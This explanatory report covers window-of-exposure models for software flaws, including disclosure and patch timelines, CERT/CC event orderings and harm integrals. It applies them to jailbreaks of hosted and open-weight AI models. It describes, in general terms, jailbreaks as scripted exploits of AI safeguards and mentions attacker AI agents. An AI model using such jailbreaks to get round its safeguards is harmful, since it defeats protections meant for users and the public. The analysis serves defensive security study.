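# Window-of-exposure models: patch speed, exploitation, and who controls the fix for hosted and open-weight AI

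## The life of a software flaw and the window of exposure

Window-of-exposure models describe how the danger from a software flaw grows and shrinks over time. The danger begins when someone learns how to exploit the flaw. It ends when the people who run the affected computers have installed a fix, which may never happen. Schneier (2000) named the models in *Full Disclosure and the Window of Exposure*. Three months later, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) published a closely related model in *Windows of Vulnerability* and compared it with several years of break-in reports. Both models concern ordinary software, such as web and mail servers, but the reasoning also applies to AI models whose protections against misuse prove flawed.

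### One flaw and its vocabulary

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a defect that lets someone make a system do what its rules forbid. One example comes from phf, a small program packaged with the NCSA and Apache web servers in the mid-1990s. It let visitors to a website look up people's names, addresses and telephone numbers. The program pasted whatever the visitor typed into a command and passed that command to the server's operating system. This is risky because certain characters, such as the semicolon, separate one command from the next. The programmers had included a routine to neutralize such characters. The CERT Coordination Center, in *phf CGI Script fails to guard against newline characters* (2001), traced the flaw to the routine's failure to catch the newline character, which also separates commands.

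An exploit is a working method for using a flaw, often a program. For phf, it was a web address with a newline in the right place, which made the server run a command of the attacker's choosing. A fix, or patch, is a change that removes a flaw or blocks its use. The patch for phf added the newline to the routine's list of dangerous characters.

Disclosure means telling the vendor or the public about a flaw. *CGI security* (Myers, 1996), for example, disclosed a flaw to the public on 5 February 1996 through Bugtraq, a mailing list for open discussion of security flaws. Sometimes attackers exploit a flaw before a patch is publicly available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) calls such a flaw a zero-day and counts 90 of them in 2025. Some writers use the term only for flaws the vendor does not yet know about.

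A fix protects nobody until someone installs it. The CERT Coordination Center (1996), a clearinghouse for reports of flaws and break-ins, reprinted an Australian advisory of 14 March 1996 that offered sites three remedies for phf: remove the program, rewrite it, or rebuild it with the corrected routine. The advisory left the decision as "the responsibility of each user or organisation". That responsibility belongs to the operator, meaning whoever runs a given copy of a program and decides what to install on it. (The CERT Coordination Center's *Terms and Definitions* uses "deployer" for much the same role.) Some operators of phf did not know they had a decision to make. The web servers did not need phf to work, but some sites had installed it by default, and Gottfrid (1996) remarked on a web-security mailing list that September that many people did not realize they were running it.

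### Seven states of a flaw, three states of a machine

Arbaugh and colleagues divide the life of a flaw into seven states. Birth is the creation of the flaw, usually by accident, and they count it only once the product is in use outside the developer's own tests. Discovery occurs when someone notices that the defect matters for security. The date is often unknown because a discoverer may tell no one. Disclosure occurs when the discoverer shares the details with a wider audience, which may be a public mailing list or only the vendor. Correction occurs when the vendor releases a software change or a new configuration that removes the flaw. Publicity occurs when knowledge of the flaw spreads widely, for example through a news story or an advisory from a response team.

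Scripting, the state that matters most for what follows, is any simplification that lets people with little or no skill use the exploit, such as a ready-made program or a clear recipe. Arbaugh and colleagues compare it to industrialization. Death comes last, when attackers can still exploit only an insignificant number of systems. Operators bring it about by patching their machines or, more often in the end, by retiring them. Attackers may also lose interest, though sometimes only for a while. Birth, discovery and disclosure must happen in that order, but correction, publicity and scripting can follow in any order.

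The model separates the history of a flaw from the history of any single machine. A machine is hardened when its operator has installed every available security fix, vulnerable when at least one is missing, and compromised once an attacker has succeeded against it. Over its working life, a machine typically alternates between hardened and vulnerable, and with luck it is never compromised. The flaw in phf was corrected, in the model's sense, by the middle of March 1996, but each web server with phf on it stayed vulnerable until its operator acted.

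A machine with every available fix counts as "hardened" even if it contains a flaw that attackers are exploiting and that has no fix. The three states track only the operator's upkeep, not the machine's overall safety, so they don't account for zero-days.

### Three flaws on the record

Arbaugh and colleagues studied how real flaws behaved, using the three with the most incidents in the CERT Coordination Center's records for 1996 to 1999. They read the summary of each incident and counted an intrusion only where the evidence clearly showed that attackers had used that flaw and got in.

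| Flaw | Disclosure | Fix | First known script | Reported intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phf | 5 February 1996 | Within weeks | June 1996 | Marked rise from August 1996; continued through November 1998 |
| IMAP, login | 2 March 1997 | 2 March 1997 | 1 May 1997 | A year or more (both IMAP flaws together) |
| IMAP, authentication | 10 July 1998, details on 16 July | 10 July 1998 | 16 July 1998 | Included above |
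| BIND | 8 April 1998 | At or shortly after disclosure | Almost two months later | About six months |

The first phf script only tried to download the server's password file, although the flaw let an attacker run any command. Most of the reported phf incidents involved just that download, and Arbaugh and colleagues read this as a sign that the intruders were running a tool they did not understand.

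IMAP is a protocol for reading mail that stays on a server. The University of Washington's IMAP server software had two buffer overflow flaws. In a buffer overflow, input too long for the memory set aside for it spills into neighboring memory, and an attacker can shape the spill so that the computer runs it as code. David Sacerdote of Secure Networks disclosed the first flaw and supplied a fix in the same message. Terry Gray of the university announced that the second flaw existed and said where to find the fix, but withheld the details. Six days later, an anonymous poster published the details with a working attack script. Arbaugh and colleagues had to treat the two flaws as one case because most reports did not say which one the attackers had used, and some later scripts combined them. The graph of intrusions still shows two separate humps. Attackers also scanned for victims, sometimes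 across blocks of several million addresses.

BIND, the software that translates internet names into numerical addresses, also had a buffer overflow. Rumors circulated that attackers had known of the flaw for months before the advisory, which would make it a zero-day, but Arbaugh and colleagues could not substantiate them. Intrusions through BIND stopped sooner than those through the other flaws, probably because operators look after internet infrastructure more attentively than a forgotten phone-book program. Even so, Arbaugh and colleagues thought six months was far too long for a machine to stay open to a flaw with a known remedy.

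Their main finding is that automation set off the mass intrusions. In each case study a fix had been out for at least a month before sites reported break-ins, and the great majority of the phf intrusions came after the script. They add a qualification: nobody can script a flaw that nobody has disclosed, so disclosure may still be a driving force at one remove. They had also expected something else. Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues (2000), in *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations*, a companion study of the same records, report that they had pictured intrusions building up slowly after discovery and falling away once a patch came out, and they say flatly that they were wrong. Reports bunched soon after the script appeared and then trailed off over a long tail. A simple formula fitted all three cases:

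C = a + b√t

Here C is the cumulative number of reported incidents, t is the time since exploitation began, and a and b are constants fitted to each flaw. Because of the square root, reports arrive fastest at the start. If we ignore a, half of the reports expected over sixteen months arrive in the first four. Data on two other flaws, in the Unix programs mountd and statd, also fit the model. Browne and colleagues therefore thought that early reports could predict the size of a wave of intrusions, though not yet its duration.

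These curves rest on self-selected reports, since only some of the sites that suffered an intrusion told anyone. Attackers and administrators also lose interest over time, so the tail of each curve may be lower than it should be. Where logs showed many victims but no dates, the researchers used the date on which someone had obtained the logs, which produced occasional spikes. The three flaws with the most incidents are also the ones attackers used most, or at least most noisily, so the sample includes no flaw that was disclosed but never scripted. The evidence for automation therefore comes from the timing within each case, which is suggestive but doesn't compare scripted with unscripted flaws. The finding that old, fixable flaws accounted for almost all the reported intrusions is better supported, at least for the unskilled attackers who left the most traces. Arbaugh and colleagues concede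 that more sophisticated intruders would probably have got in anyway.

### The window and its two dimensions

Schneier's model has only five phases. In the first, the flaw exists but nobody knows of it. In the second, someone has discovered it but not announced it, and the risk may be enormous or nil, depending on who found it. The third begins with the announcement. The fourth begins when somebody publishes an automatic attack tool, which sharply increases the number of people able to exploit the flaw. In the fifth, the vendor issues a patch, and the risk declines as operators install it. Some never do, so some risk remains until they replace their worn-out systems.

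A year later, Schneier's *Full Disclosure* (2001) graphed the idea, plotting danger against time. The window of exposure is the area under the curve, and the aim is to make it small. Schneier gives the attack tool its own phase because a tool separates skill from ability, so once one capable person has written it, anyone can copy it for free and use it. This reasoning agrees with the incident records.

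The records fit the order of Schneier's phases less well. He puts the attack tool before the patch, but in the three case studies the patch came first, and Browne and colleagues name his curve among those their data contradict. Schneier allowed that phases vary in length and that some never happen, so the disagreement is about the curve's typical shape. Exposure can still be treated as the area under the curve. If anything, the case studies make the last phase more important, because most of the recorded harm occurred after a fix existed but before operators had installed it.

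Schneier sees two ways to reduce this area, one for each dimension. One is to keep down the number of people who can exploit the flaw, by limiting what the public learns about it and restricting attack tools. The other is to shorten the time, with faster patches from vendors and faster installation by administrators. The dispute over whether to publish flaws is largely about which of the two works better. Schneier thought both disappointing in practice, because information leaks and administrators leave patches uninstalled. A series of credit card thefts in early 2000 relied on a flaw in Microsoft's web server for which a patch had been out for a year and a half. He preferred to detect attacks in progress and respond to them, whatever flaw they used. He had a commercial interest in this approach, since he was then running a company that sold such monitoring, but the argument does not depend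 on it.

He argued that both approaches disappoint because the size and shape of the window are for the most part "not under the control of any central authority". This is the part of his argument most relevant to AI. A researcher who keeps a flaw secret cannot stop another from publishing it, and a vendor who releases a patch cannot make administrators install it. With phf, some people wrote the fix, others announced it, and thousands more had to apply it, with nobody in charge of the whole process.

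### Hosted and open-weight models

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it over a network. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. Developers of both kinds commonly add safeguards, meaning training, filters or monitoring meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block.

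The older vocabulary of software security fits AI models fairly well. A gap in the safeguards is a flaw, a jailbreak is an exploit, and retraining the model or adding a filter is a fix. A jailbreak that works for anyone who copies it from a web forum is already scripted, in Arbaugh and colleagues' sense of the word.

A hosted model has one operator, the provider, who also writes the fix. An open-weight model has as many operators as there are people running copies of it, so its developer is in roughly the same position as phf's developers in 1996. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model can neither recall the weights nor guarantee that users will adopt an update. Schneier's remark about central authority may therefore be false of hosted models,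 or false for only some parts of the window. Which parts does a company control when it serves a model from its own computers, and which does a developer lose control of by publishing the weights?

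## In what order a flaw is found, fixed and attacked

Schneier put the attack tool before the patch, but in the incident records of Arbaugh and colleagues, the patch came first. In *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, Householder and Spring (2022) worked out every order in which people can learn of a flaw, fix it and attack it, and then asked which orders reflect well on the people involved. Their model, which they worked on at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), is meant for judging coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling a vendor about a flaw privately so that a fix can be ready before the public hears of it.

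### Six events

The model starts with a flaw that at least one person already knows about, so it needs no states for birth and discovery. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* defines what can happen next.

| Event | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V, vendor aware | The vendor learns of the flaw, by whatever route |
| F, fix ready | The vendor has a fix that an operator could install, if the operator knew of it |
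| D, fix deployed | The operator has installed the fix |
| P, public aware | The public learns of the flaw, for example from an announcement, a news report or a comparison of old and new versions of the program |
| X, exploit public | Someone publishes an exploit in enough detail for others to reproduce it |
| A, attacks observed | Someone finds evidence that attackers have used the flaw |

X and A together replace what Arbaugh and colleagues called scripting. CERT/CC separated them because an attacker can use an exploit for months without publishing it, and a researcher can publish one that nobody uses. The model has no event for the creation of a private exploit, because outsiders almost never see it. A marks the first attack that somebody noticed, which may come well after the first actual attack.

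### From 720 orderings to 70

A history contains each of the six events exactly once, which gives 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 orders. Most of these make no sense, and CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* applies three rules to remove them.

A vendor must know about a flaw (V) before it can fix it (F), and the fix must exist before an operator can install it (D). Only one of the six possible orders of these three events meets this rule, so 120 of the 720 histories remain.

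The next rule makes the simplifying assumption that vendors know at least as much as the public does, so if P comes before V, V must follow immediately. This removes another 10 histories. The last rule is that publishing an exploit also makes the flaw public, so if X comes before P, P must follow immediately. This removes 40 more and leaves 70.

No such rule applies to attacks. CERT/CC's *CS Transitions* gives two reasons why A can happen long before P. Investigators may see an attack and only later work out which flaw it used. Also, a small group of attackers may have an exploit that other attackers lack, in which case publishing the flaw could help the others more than it helps defenders.

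### Skill and luck

CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* lists 12 preferred orderings. Nine of them together place vendor awareness (V), a ready fix (F) and a deployed fix (D) each before public awareness (P), a public exploit (X) and attacks (A). A vendor can't act on a flaw it doesn't know about, and CERT/CC regards attacks that precede vendor awareness as a complete failure of the process. Once the public knows about a flaw, attackers do too, so it is better to have a fix ready by then and better still to have it installed.

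Two further preferences put P before X and before A, because many operators have to install the fix themselves and will not do so until they hear of the flaw. The remaining preference, X before A, is the most open to dispute. CERT/CC holds it because attackers have a larger advantage when they use an exploit that defenders have never seen, and does not mean it as advice to publish exploits.

A good ordering can come about by chance, so CERT/CC needed to estimate what chance alone would produce. Because nobody can observe a world in which people handle flaws without skill, CERT/CC's *A Random Walk through CVD States* assumes one in which every event that the rules allow next is equally likely. At the start only V, P, X and A are possible, so each has a probability of one in four. The probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities at each step.

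The worst history is A, X, P, V, F, D. Attackers exploit a flaw that neither the vendor nor the public knows about. Somebody then posts the exploit, which reveals the flaw to the public and, through them, to the vendor. Work on a fix can begin only then, and operators install it last. This history satisfies none of the 12 preferences. Its chance is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, because after the first two events the rules allow only one order for the rest.

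In the best history (V, F, D, P, X, A), the vendor learns of the flaw, writes a fix and gets it installed before any announcement. When somebody publishes an exploit and attackers try it, the systems no longer have the flaw. All 12 preferences hold. Under the baseline, the chance of this history is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/384, so the worst history is 32 times as likely.

Real cases often fall somewhere in between. *Uncoordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Childs, 2024) describes a flaw that the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research program at the security company Trend Micro, caught attackers using. The program reported it to Microsoft in May 2024, and Microsoft released an update in July. A came before V, which is bad, but Microsoft seems to have had a fix ready before the public heard of the flaw.

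To find the baseline chance of any one ordering, CERT/CC adds up the chances of all the histories that contain it. CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* gives these results for the nine preferences that involve the vendor or the fix:

| | Before P | Before X | Before A |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, vendor aware | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| F, fix ready | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| D, fix deployed | 0.037 | 0.167 | 0.187 |

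Under the baseline, the vendor learns of a flaw before attacks begin three times in four, so this ordering is little evidence of skill. A fix is deployed before the public learns of the flaw only about once in 27 times, so CERT/CC interprets repeated success at this as skill rather than luck. To rank the 70 histories, CERT/CC scores each one by adding −log(f) for every preferred ordering it satisfies, where f is that ordering's baseline chance. Deployment before public awareness therefore adds more than eleven times as much to the score as vendor awareness before attacks.

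For a collection of flaws there is a simpler measure, which Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, write as

skill = (observed share − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A skill of 1 means that the good ordering always occurred, 0 means that it occurred as often as the baseline predicts, and a negative value means that it occurred less often than that.

All of this assumes equal chances, which is a convention rather than a measurement. The baseline treats a fix and an exploit as equally likely to come next, even though writing and testing a fix may take weeks and posting an exploit takes minutes. CERT/CC says that real data are unlikely ever to look like the baseline. The skill figures are much better for comparing vendors or periods than for showing how far anyone has exceeded chance.

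### Who installs the fix

Earlier models had a patch release event. CERT/CC replaced it with F (fix ready) and D (fix deployed) because a release event does not distinguish between the two ways software now reaches its users.

With shipped software, which CERT/CC calls "shrinkwrap", the vendor and the operator are different people. After the vendor finishes the fix, the operator usually has to hear about it before installing it, and attackers can read the same announcement. P therefore normally comes between F and D. With software that the vendor runs on its own computers and offers over a network, the vendor is also the operator, so it can install a fix as soon as it is ready without telling anyone. P may still come before D, for instance if a customer complains in public, but installing the fix doesn't require it.

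The baseline makes it possible to put numbers on this difference. The calculation that follows is the report's own, not CERT/CC's.

For the fix to be in place before attacks begin, V, F and D must all come before A. V comes before A with a chance of 3/4, because three of the four possible first events are V itself or P and X, which lead straight to V. After that, F and A are equally likely to happen next at every step where either can happen, so the chance that F also comes before A is half of 3/4, or 3/8. The same holds for D and A once F has happened, which halves the chance again to 3/16.

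The race against X works the same way, except that the chances start at 2/3 and fall to 1/3 and then 1/6. Against P the chances are lower, because publishing an exploit also makes the flaw public. At each of the three steps, one event moves the fix forward and two events, P and X, end the race, so the chances are 1/3, 1/9 and 1/27.

If the vendor deploys the fix as soon as it is ready, F and D become one event, so the last race no longer applies and D has the same values as F. If the operator never installs the fix, D never happens, so it cannot come before any other event.

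| Who installs the fix | D before P | D before X | D before A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate operator, at some point | 1/27 = 0.037 | 1/6 = 0.167 | 3/16 = 0.187 |
| The vendor, as soon as it is ready | 1/9 = 0.111 | 1/3 = 0.333 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These fractions match the values that CERT/CC published for D and F (3/16 is 0.1875, which appears there as 0.187). As a second check, 11 of the 70 listed histories put D before P, and their listed chances add up to 0.037. The zeros follow from the meaning of "before". They cannot come from the list, because every history on it includes D, so the model does not cover an operator who never patches.

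Merging F and D triples the chance that deployment comes before public awareness and doubles the other two chances. Of the 70 histories, 34 have F and D next to each other, including both the best and the worst. A vendor that runs its own software, such as the provider of a hosted AI model, can still be the last to hear of a flaw, and under the baseline, attacks come before the fix in five cases out of eight.

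The calculation also shows that the skill measure favours vendors who run their own software. Such a vendor would deploy fixes before attacks in 37.5% of cases if it did no better than chance. Against the published baseline for D, that gives a skill of 0.23, even though the vendor's only advantage is that it controls the servers. A fair comparison between vendor-run and shipped software needs a different baseline for each.

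### Silent fixes, partial fixes and many vendors

A vendor of shipped software sometimes includes a fix in an ordinary update without mentioning the flaw. Operators who install the update are protected before the public knows about the flaw, so D can come before P even though the vendor runs none of the machines. This is why CERT/CC did not make P a condition for D. But operators who don't know about the flaw lack the main reason to install the update quickly, and attackers can compare the old and new versions to find out what changed. They can't make this comparison if the vendor never distributes its software.

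Heng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures*, give some idea of how often flaws are fixed without being disclosed. They took a random sample of 312 flaws in Java software from a public catalog and spent about 1,000 hours reconstructing their histories from advisories, code repositories and forums. The fix came before disclosure for 268 flaws and after it for 19. For another 18 they found a fix by the vendor but no disclosure, and seven had no fix.

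The count of 18 is probably too low for silent fixes in general, since a flaw fixed in complete silence would never have entered the catalog. The count of 268 may be too high, because where an advisory gave only a date, the researchers assumed that the fix came first unless the vendor said otherwise.

Partial fixes cause more trouble for the model, because it permanently counts a system as fixed once D has happened. In December 2021 Apache disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to keep logs. The flaw let attackers run code of their choice, and version 2.15.0 was supposed to remove it. On 13 December Apache released version 2.16.0, and the next day it announced that the earlier fix had been incomplete in certain configurations. Heng and colleagues report that some 18,560 software packages had to update twice.

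The remaining hole was cataloged as a new flaw with its own number, and the model can treat it the same way. The new flaw then has a fairly good history, because F comes a day before P. The old flaw also looks resolved for any operator who installed 2.15.0 promptly. Neither history shows that this operator's system may have stayed open to attack the whole time. To capture that, D would have to mean that the fix works on the operator's system, which is harder to observe than whether it was installed.

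When a flaw affects many vendors, the order of events can differ for each one. CERT/CC's *States* separates the events specific to each participant (V, F and D) from those that are the same for everyone (P, X and A). Ten vendors can have ten different dates for F, but the flaw becomes public for all of them at the same time.

CERT/CC's *Measuring and Benchmarking MPCVD* gives the example of five vendors, four of which have a fix ready and want to publish. If they publish, the fifth vendor's customers are exposed to attack with no fix available. If they wait, the other four vendors' customers go without a fix that already exists, and news of the flaw may leak anyway. CERT/CC found no agreed policy for this. The usual practice is to follow the majority, with some allowance for how many users each vendor has and how much is at stake for them. CERT/CC proposes scoring such a case by how well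 the typical vendor does and how little results vary between vendors, because the average can be good even when one group of customers did badly.

In the Log4j case, CERT/CC notified around 1,600 vendors after the flaw became public. This is some evidence against the rule that vendors know whatever the public knows, since CERT/CC would have had less need to notify them if they had all known at once.

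Histories also split by operator, because each operator has its own D. A shipped product with 10,000 operators has 10,000 histories that differ only in when, or whether, D occurs, while vendor-run software can come close to having a single history.

### What order leaves out

Public records seldom contain enough dates to place a real flaw in one of the 70 histories. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected open data on 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. None had a date for when the vendor was told, and only 590 had a date for the fix. Each organization keeps the date it installed a fix private.

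After setting aside unreliable dates, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy compared fix and exploitation dates for 455 flaws. The evidence of a fix came before the evidence of exploitation for 307 flaws and after it for 59. For the other 89, they could not tell which came first, because both dates fell on the same day and at least one had no time attached. Even where the dates give an order, it is less certain than it looks, because most of the exploitation dates record when a catalog listed the flaw, and attackers had usually started earlier.

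The order of events is easier to establish for a single vendor with good records. CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* covers 2,694 flaws that Microsoft patched between March 2017 and May 2020. The fix was ready before public awareness for 97% of them and before observed attacks for 99%. Both figures measure when the fix was ready (F), not when Microsoft's customers installed it, and the 99% counts flaws with no observed attacks as successes.

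Pauley and colleagues started from attacks instead. Over two years, they ran about 300 servers at a time in Amazon's cloud, constantly moved them to new addresses, and recorded the unsolicited traffic they received. The traffic included about 146,000 attempts to exploit 63 newly published flaws. They used the publication dates of intrusion-detection rules in place of patch dates. These rules let a network recognize and block a particular attack, and they assumed that operators installed each rule at once.

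By this measure, the defense was in place before the first attack for 56% of the flaws. Since F and D coincide in these data by assumption, the fair baseline is the one for F, which gives a skill of 0.29. Pauley and colleagues also scored the 56% against the baseline for separate deployment, the error described above, and got 0.46.

When they counted attempts instead of flaws, the figure rose from 56% to 95%. The two figures differ because the order depends only on the first attack. Where the first attack came before the defensive rule, it was often by only a few days, and most attempts came after the rule existed. The model counts each such case as a defeat, whether the gap lasted a day or a year and whether attackers made one attempt in that time or 10,000. CERT/CC acknowledges that the interval between events sometimes matters more than their order.

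Small changes in timing can also reverse the order of these events. Pauley and colleagues recalculated the results as if detection-rule writers had received advance notice of every flaw for which they actually produced a rule within 30 days of publication. Under that assumption, the share of flaws with a defense in place before the first attack rose to 65%.

The 95% figure is probably too favorable to defenders, since real operators do not install every rule on the day it appears, and those using the free version receive the rules 30 days late. Half of the unprotected attempts came within 30 days of publication, so this delay matters a good deal. The figure also counts attempts against servers that existed only to record them, so it does not measure how many real systems attackers broke into or what they did there.

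## Harm as an area under a curve

Schneier's window of exposure is the area under a graph of danger against time. It accounts for the delays between events, which an ordering of those events leaves out. Schneier's graph has no units, so to compare windows we have to break danger down into measurable quantities.

### The harm integral

Suppose N systems share a flaw disclosed on day 0. On day t, attackers can harm a system only if an exploit exists and the system's operator has not installed the fix. Let u(t) be the share of systems unfixed on day t, and e(t) the chance that an exploit exists by then. If the two are independent, the expected share of exploitable systems is u(t) × e(t).

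An exploitable system may still escape attack. We therefore multiply by r(t), the number of successful attacks per exploitable system per day, and by d(t), the average damage per attack. Adding up the days gives the expected harm:

H = N ∫ u(t) e(t) r(t) d(t) dt

If the attack rate and the damage stay constant, they come out of the integral:

H = N r d × ∫ u(t) e(t) dt

The remaining integral gives the exposure-days, the number of days an average system is both unfixed and exploitable. In an invented example, 10,000 systems average 85 exposure-days each, for a total of 850,000 system-days. If attackers succeed once per 1,000 system-days and each success costs $5,000, the harm is 850 successful attacks and $4.25 million in losses. Halving any one factor halves the total, so it matters who can reduce each one.

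In ordinary software, the vendor and the operators share control of u(t). The vendor determines when a fix becomes available and can make it easier to install, for instance through automatic updates. Each operator decides when to install it.

Attackers, and researchers who publish exploits, largely determine e(t). The vendor can also raise it by releasing a fix, which shows attackers where to look.

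Attackers also choose r(t), though operators can lower it by blocking known attacks or taking a system off the internet. Publishing an exploit probably raises r(t), since more people can then attack. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction V7* compared flaws that attackers had exploited. About a third had published exploit code, and these drew nearly 15 times as much exploitation activity as the rest, across six times as many organizations. Some of this gap may exist because people write exploit code for the flaws that attackers already want most.

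Operators have the most influence over d(t), through what they store on a system and what they connect it to. They can reduce it by segmentation, dividing a network so that a break-in at one machine does not open the others. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, Faghani (2026) simulated 260 connected systems facing a flood of newly found flaws, with a risk score that weights compromised systems by their importance. In a network dominated by a few hubs, weakening the connections by 60% left a score of 0.83, doubling the capacity to repair flaws left 0.66, and doing both left 0.62. By these figures, doubling repair capacity reduced risk more than segmentation did, although Faghani's summary credits segmentation with the larger effect in such networks.

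### The model of Lohn and Jackson

In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), Lohn and Jackson of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology assigned values to u(t) and e(t) to find out which advances in AI would help defenders more than attackers. Their three-part model leaves out the attack rate and the damage, so it gives the share of systems that attackers could exploit on each day.

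The first is the time needed to write the fix. In the data they used, 78% of fixes existed before the flaw became public. For the other 22%, they fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard formula for waiting times:

W(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/18.2)^0.57)

W(t) is the share of these late fixes that vendors have finished by day t. Vendors finish 63% of them within 18.2 days, which is the scale parameter. Because the shape parameter, 0.57, is below 1, the longer a fix has been missing, the less likely it is to arrive on any given day. Lohn and Jackson take this to mean that developers prefer to work on recent flaws. Half of the late fixes arrive within ten days, but a few take so long that the mean is 29 days.

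The second part is uptake. The share of systems whose operators have installed the fix s days after its release is

D(s) = 1 − e^(−s/144)

Each day, operators fix about 0.7% of the systems still unfixed. The mean delay is 144 days and the median about 100, a figure Lohn and Jackson took from an earlier measurement of how operators install fixes.

The third part is the chance that an exploit exists:

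e(t) = 0.135 t^0.349 e^(−0.00079t)

This curve rises steeply and then flattens, reaching 30% on day 10, 50% on day 47 and 79% after a year. Lohn and Jackson assume that attackers can spread a finished exploit immediately, so they add no further delay for attackers.

Nobody can install a fix before it exists, so the two delays on the defenders' side have to be added together. The operation for this is a convolution. For each day τ on which the fix might appear, we multiply the chance of its appearing then by the share of systems whose operators install it in the remaining t − τ days, and add up the results:

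F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ w(τ) D(t − τ) dτ

Here w is the density of W, the chance per day that the fix arrives. The unfixed share is u(t) = 1 − F(t), and the exploitable share is u(t)e(t).

| Days since disclosure | Systems unfixed | Exploit exists | Systems exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 30% | 29% |
| 55 | 79% | 52% | 41% |
| 100 | 60% | 62% | 37% |
| 365 | 11% | 79% | 8.5% |

The peak of 41% on day 55 and the 8.5% after a year are Lohn and Jackson's results. The other figures are this report's calculations from their equations. The peak falls between the first weeks, when attackers have few exploits, and the end of the year, when few unfixed systems remain.

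### Why deployment matters most

The accompanying policy brief, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), changes one delay at a time. If vendors wrote every fix instantly, the peak would fall by about 13% and the exploitable share on day 100 by about 20%. If operators installed fixes five times faster, the peak would fall by about 25%. The brief gives the day-100 reduction as "400 percent", but a share can't fall by more than 100%. The equations give a drop from 37% to about 10%, so "400 percent" presumably means a factor of four.

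Instant exploits would raise the exploitable share on day 100 by 60%. If vendors could also write fixes instantly, the share would still be 30% higher than with today's delays, because operators would install the fixes no faster than before. Lohn and Jackson conclude that research money should prioritize deploying fixes over writing them. That includes tools for testing fixes, since many administrators delay installing them for fear that a faulty one will disrupt their systems.

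These comparisons concern single days. The area under the whole curve shows the effect on total harm, and the example that follows is the report's own arithmetic. Suppose first that the fix is ready at disclosure. Then u(t) is simply e^(−βt), where β is one divided by the mean uptake time. With A = 0.135, a = 0.349 and b = 0.00079, the exposure-days are

∫₀^∞ A t^a e^(−bt) e^(−βt) dt = A Γ(a+1) / (b+β)^(a+1)

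The gamma function, Γ, extends factorials to numbers between the integers, and Γ(1.349) is about 0.891. For a mean uptake time of 144 days, b + β is 0.00773, and raising this to the power 1.349 gives 0.00142. The numerator is 0.135 × 0.891 = 0.120, and dividing it by 0.00142 gives about 85 exposure-days. The table also covers faster uptake, fixes that the vendor still has to write, and exploits that exist from the first day.

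| Mean uptake time | Exploits follow the curve, fix ready | Exploits follow the curve, fix still to be written | Exploits exist from day zero, fix ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 days | 85 | 105 | 144 |
| 29 days (five times faster) | 11 | 27 | 29 |
| 1 day | 0.12 | 14 | 1 |
| No uptake, first year only | 243 | 243 | 365 |

When the vendor still has to write the fix and uptake takes 144 days on average, writing the fix instantly would remove 20 of the 105 exposure-days, while making uptake five times faster would remove 78. Most flaws have a fix ready at disclosure, so across all flaws, writing fixes instantly would lower average exposure only from about 89 exposure-days to 85.

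Writing the fix instantly removes 29 days of average delay, and making uptake five times faster removes 115. Each day removed saves about two-thirds of an exposure-day in both cases, so deployment matters more in this model only because it has more days of delay to remove.

The ranking therefore depends on operators being slow to install fixes. If they take an average of one day, a flaw with a fix ready causes 0.12 exposure-days and one without a fix yet causes 14, so nearly all the exposure comes from waiting for the fix. Lohn and Jackson's advice thus reverses for a vendor that runs its own software and installs fixes at once.

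Faster uptake also reduces exposure more than proportionally when attackers need time to write an exploit. Making uptake five times faster cuts exposure-days nearly eightfold, from 85 to 11, because many operators install the fix before an exploit exists. If exploits exist from day zero, exposure-days equal the mean uptake time, so they fall only in proportion to it. The day-zero case is no longer far-fetched. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 campaign in which an attacker's AI agents achieved their first real intrusion in under four hours.

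### How far the assumptions hold

Lohn and Jackson say that their inputs are uncertain and invite others to dispute them. Their printed formula for the total delay convolves two cumulative functions, W and D, but one of them should be a density. The printed version would grow without limit over time, so it cannot be a probability. The corrected version above reproduces both the 41% and the 8.5%, which suggests that the mistake is only in the printed equation.

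The exploit curve peaks at about 80% around day 442, then falls to 68% by day 1,000 and 13% after ten years. This is an error, because the chance that somebody has written an exploit by a given date cannot fall as the date moves later. It probably arose because Lohn and Jackson used the formula for a density as a cumulative probability. They based the curve on *The Effect of Common Vulnerability Scoring System Metrics on Vulnerability Exploit Delay*, in which Feutrill, Ranathunga and colleagues used a power law with an exponential cutoff as a density.

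This hardly matters for the cases in the table, since operators have fixed most systems before day 442. Holding the curve at its peak from then on would add less than 0.2 to the 85 exposure-days. It does matter if nobody installs the fix, because the formula then gives a lifetime total of about 1,840 exposure-days when the true total has no limit. The last row of the table stops after a year for this reason. *SecScore* (2024) avoids the problem by fitting true cumulative distributions to the exploit delays of 27,432 flaws, including those where the exploit came before the public record of the flaw.

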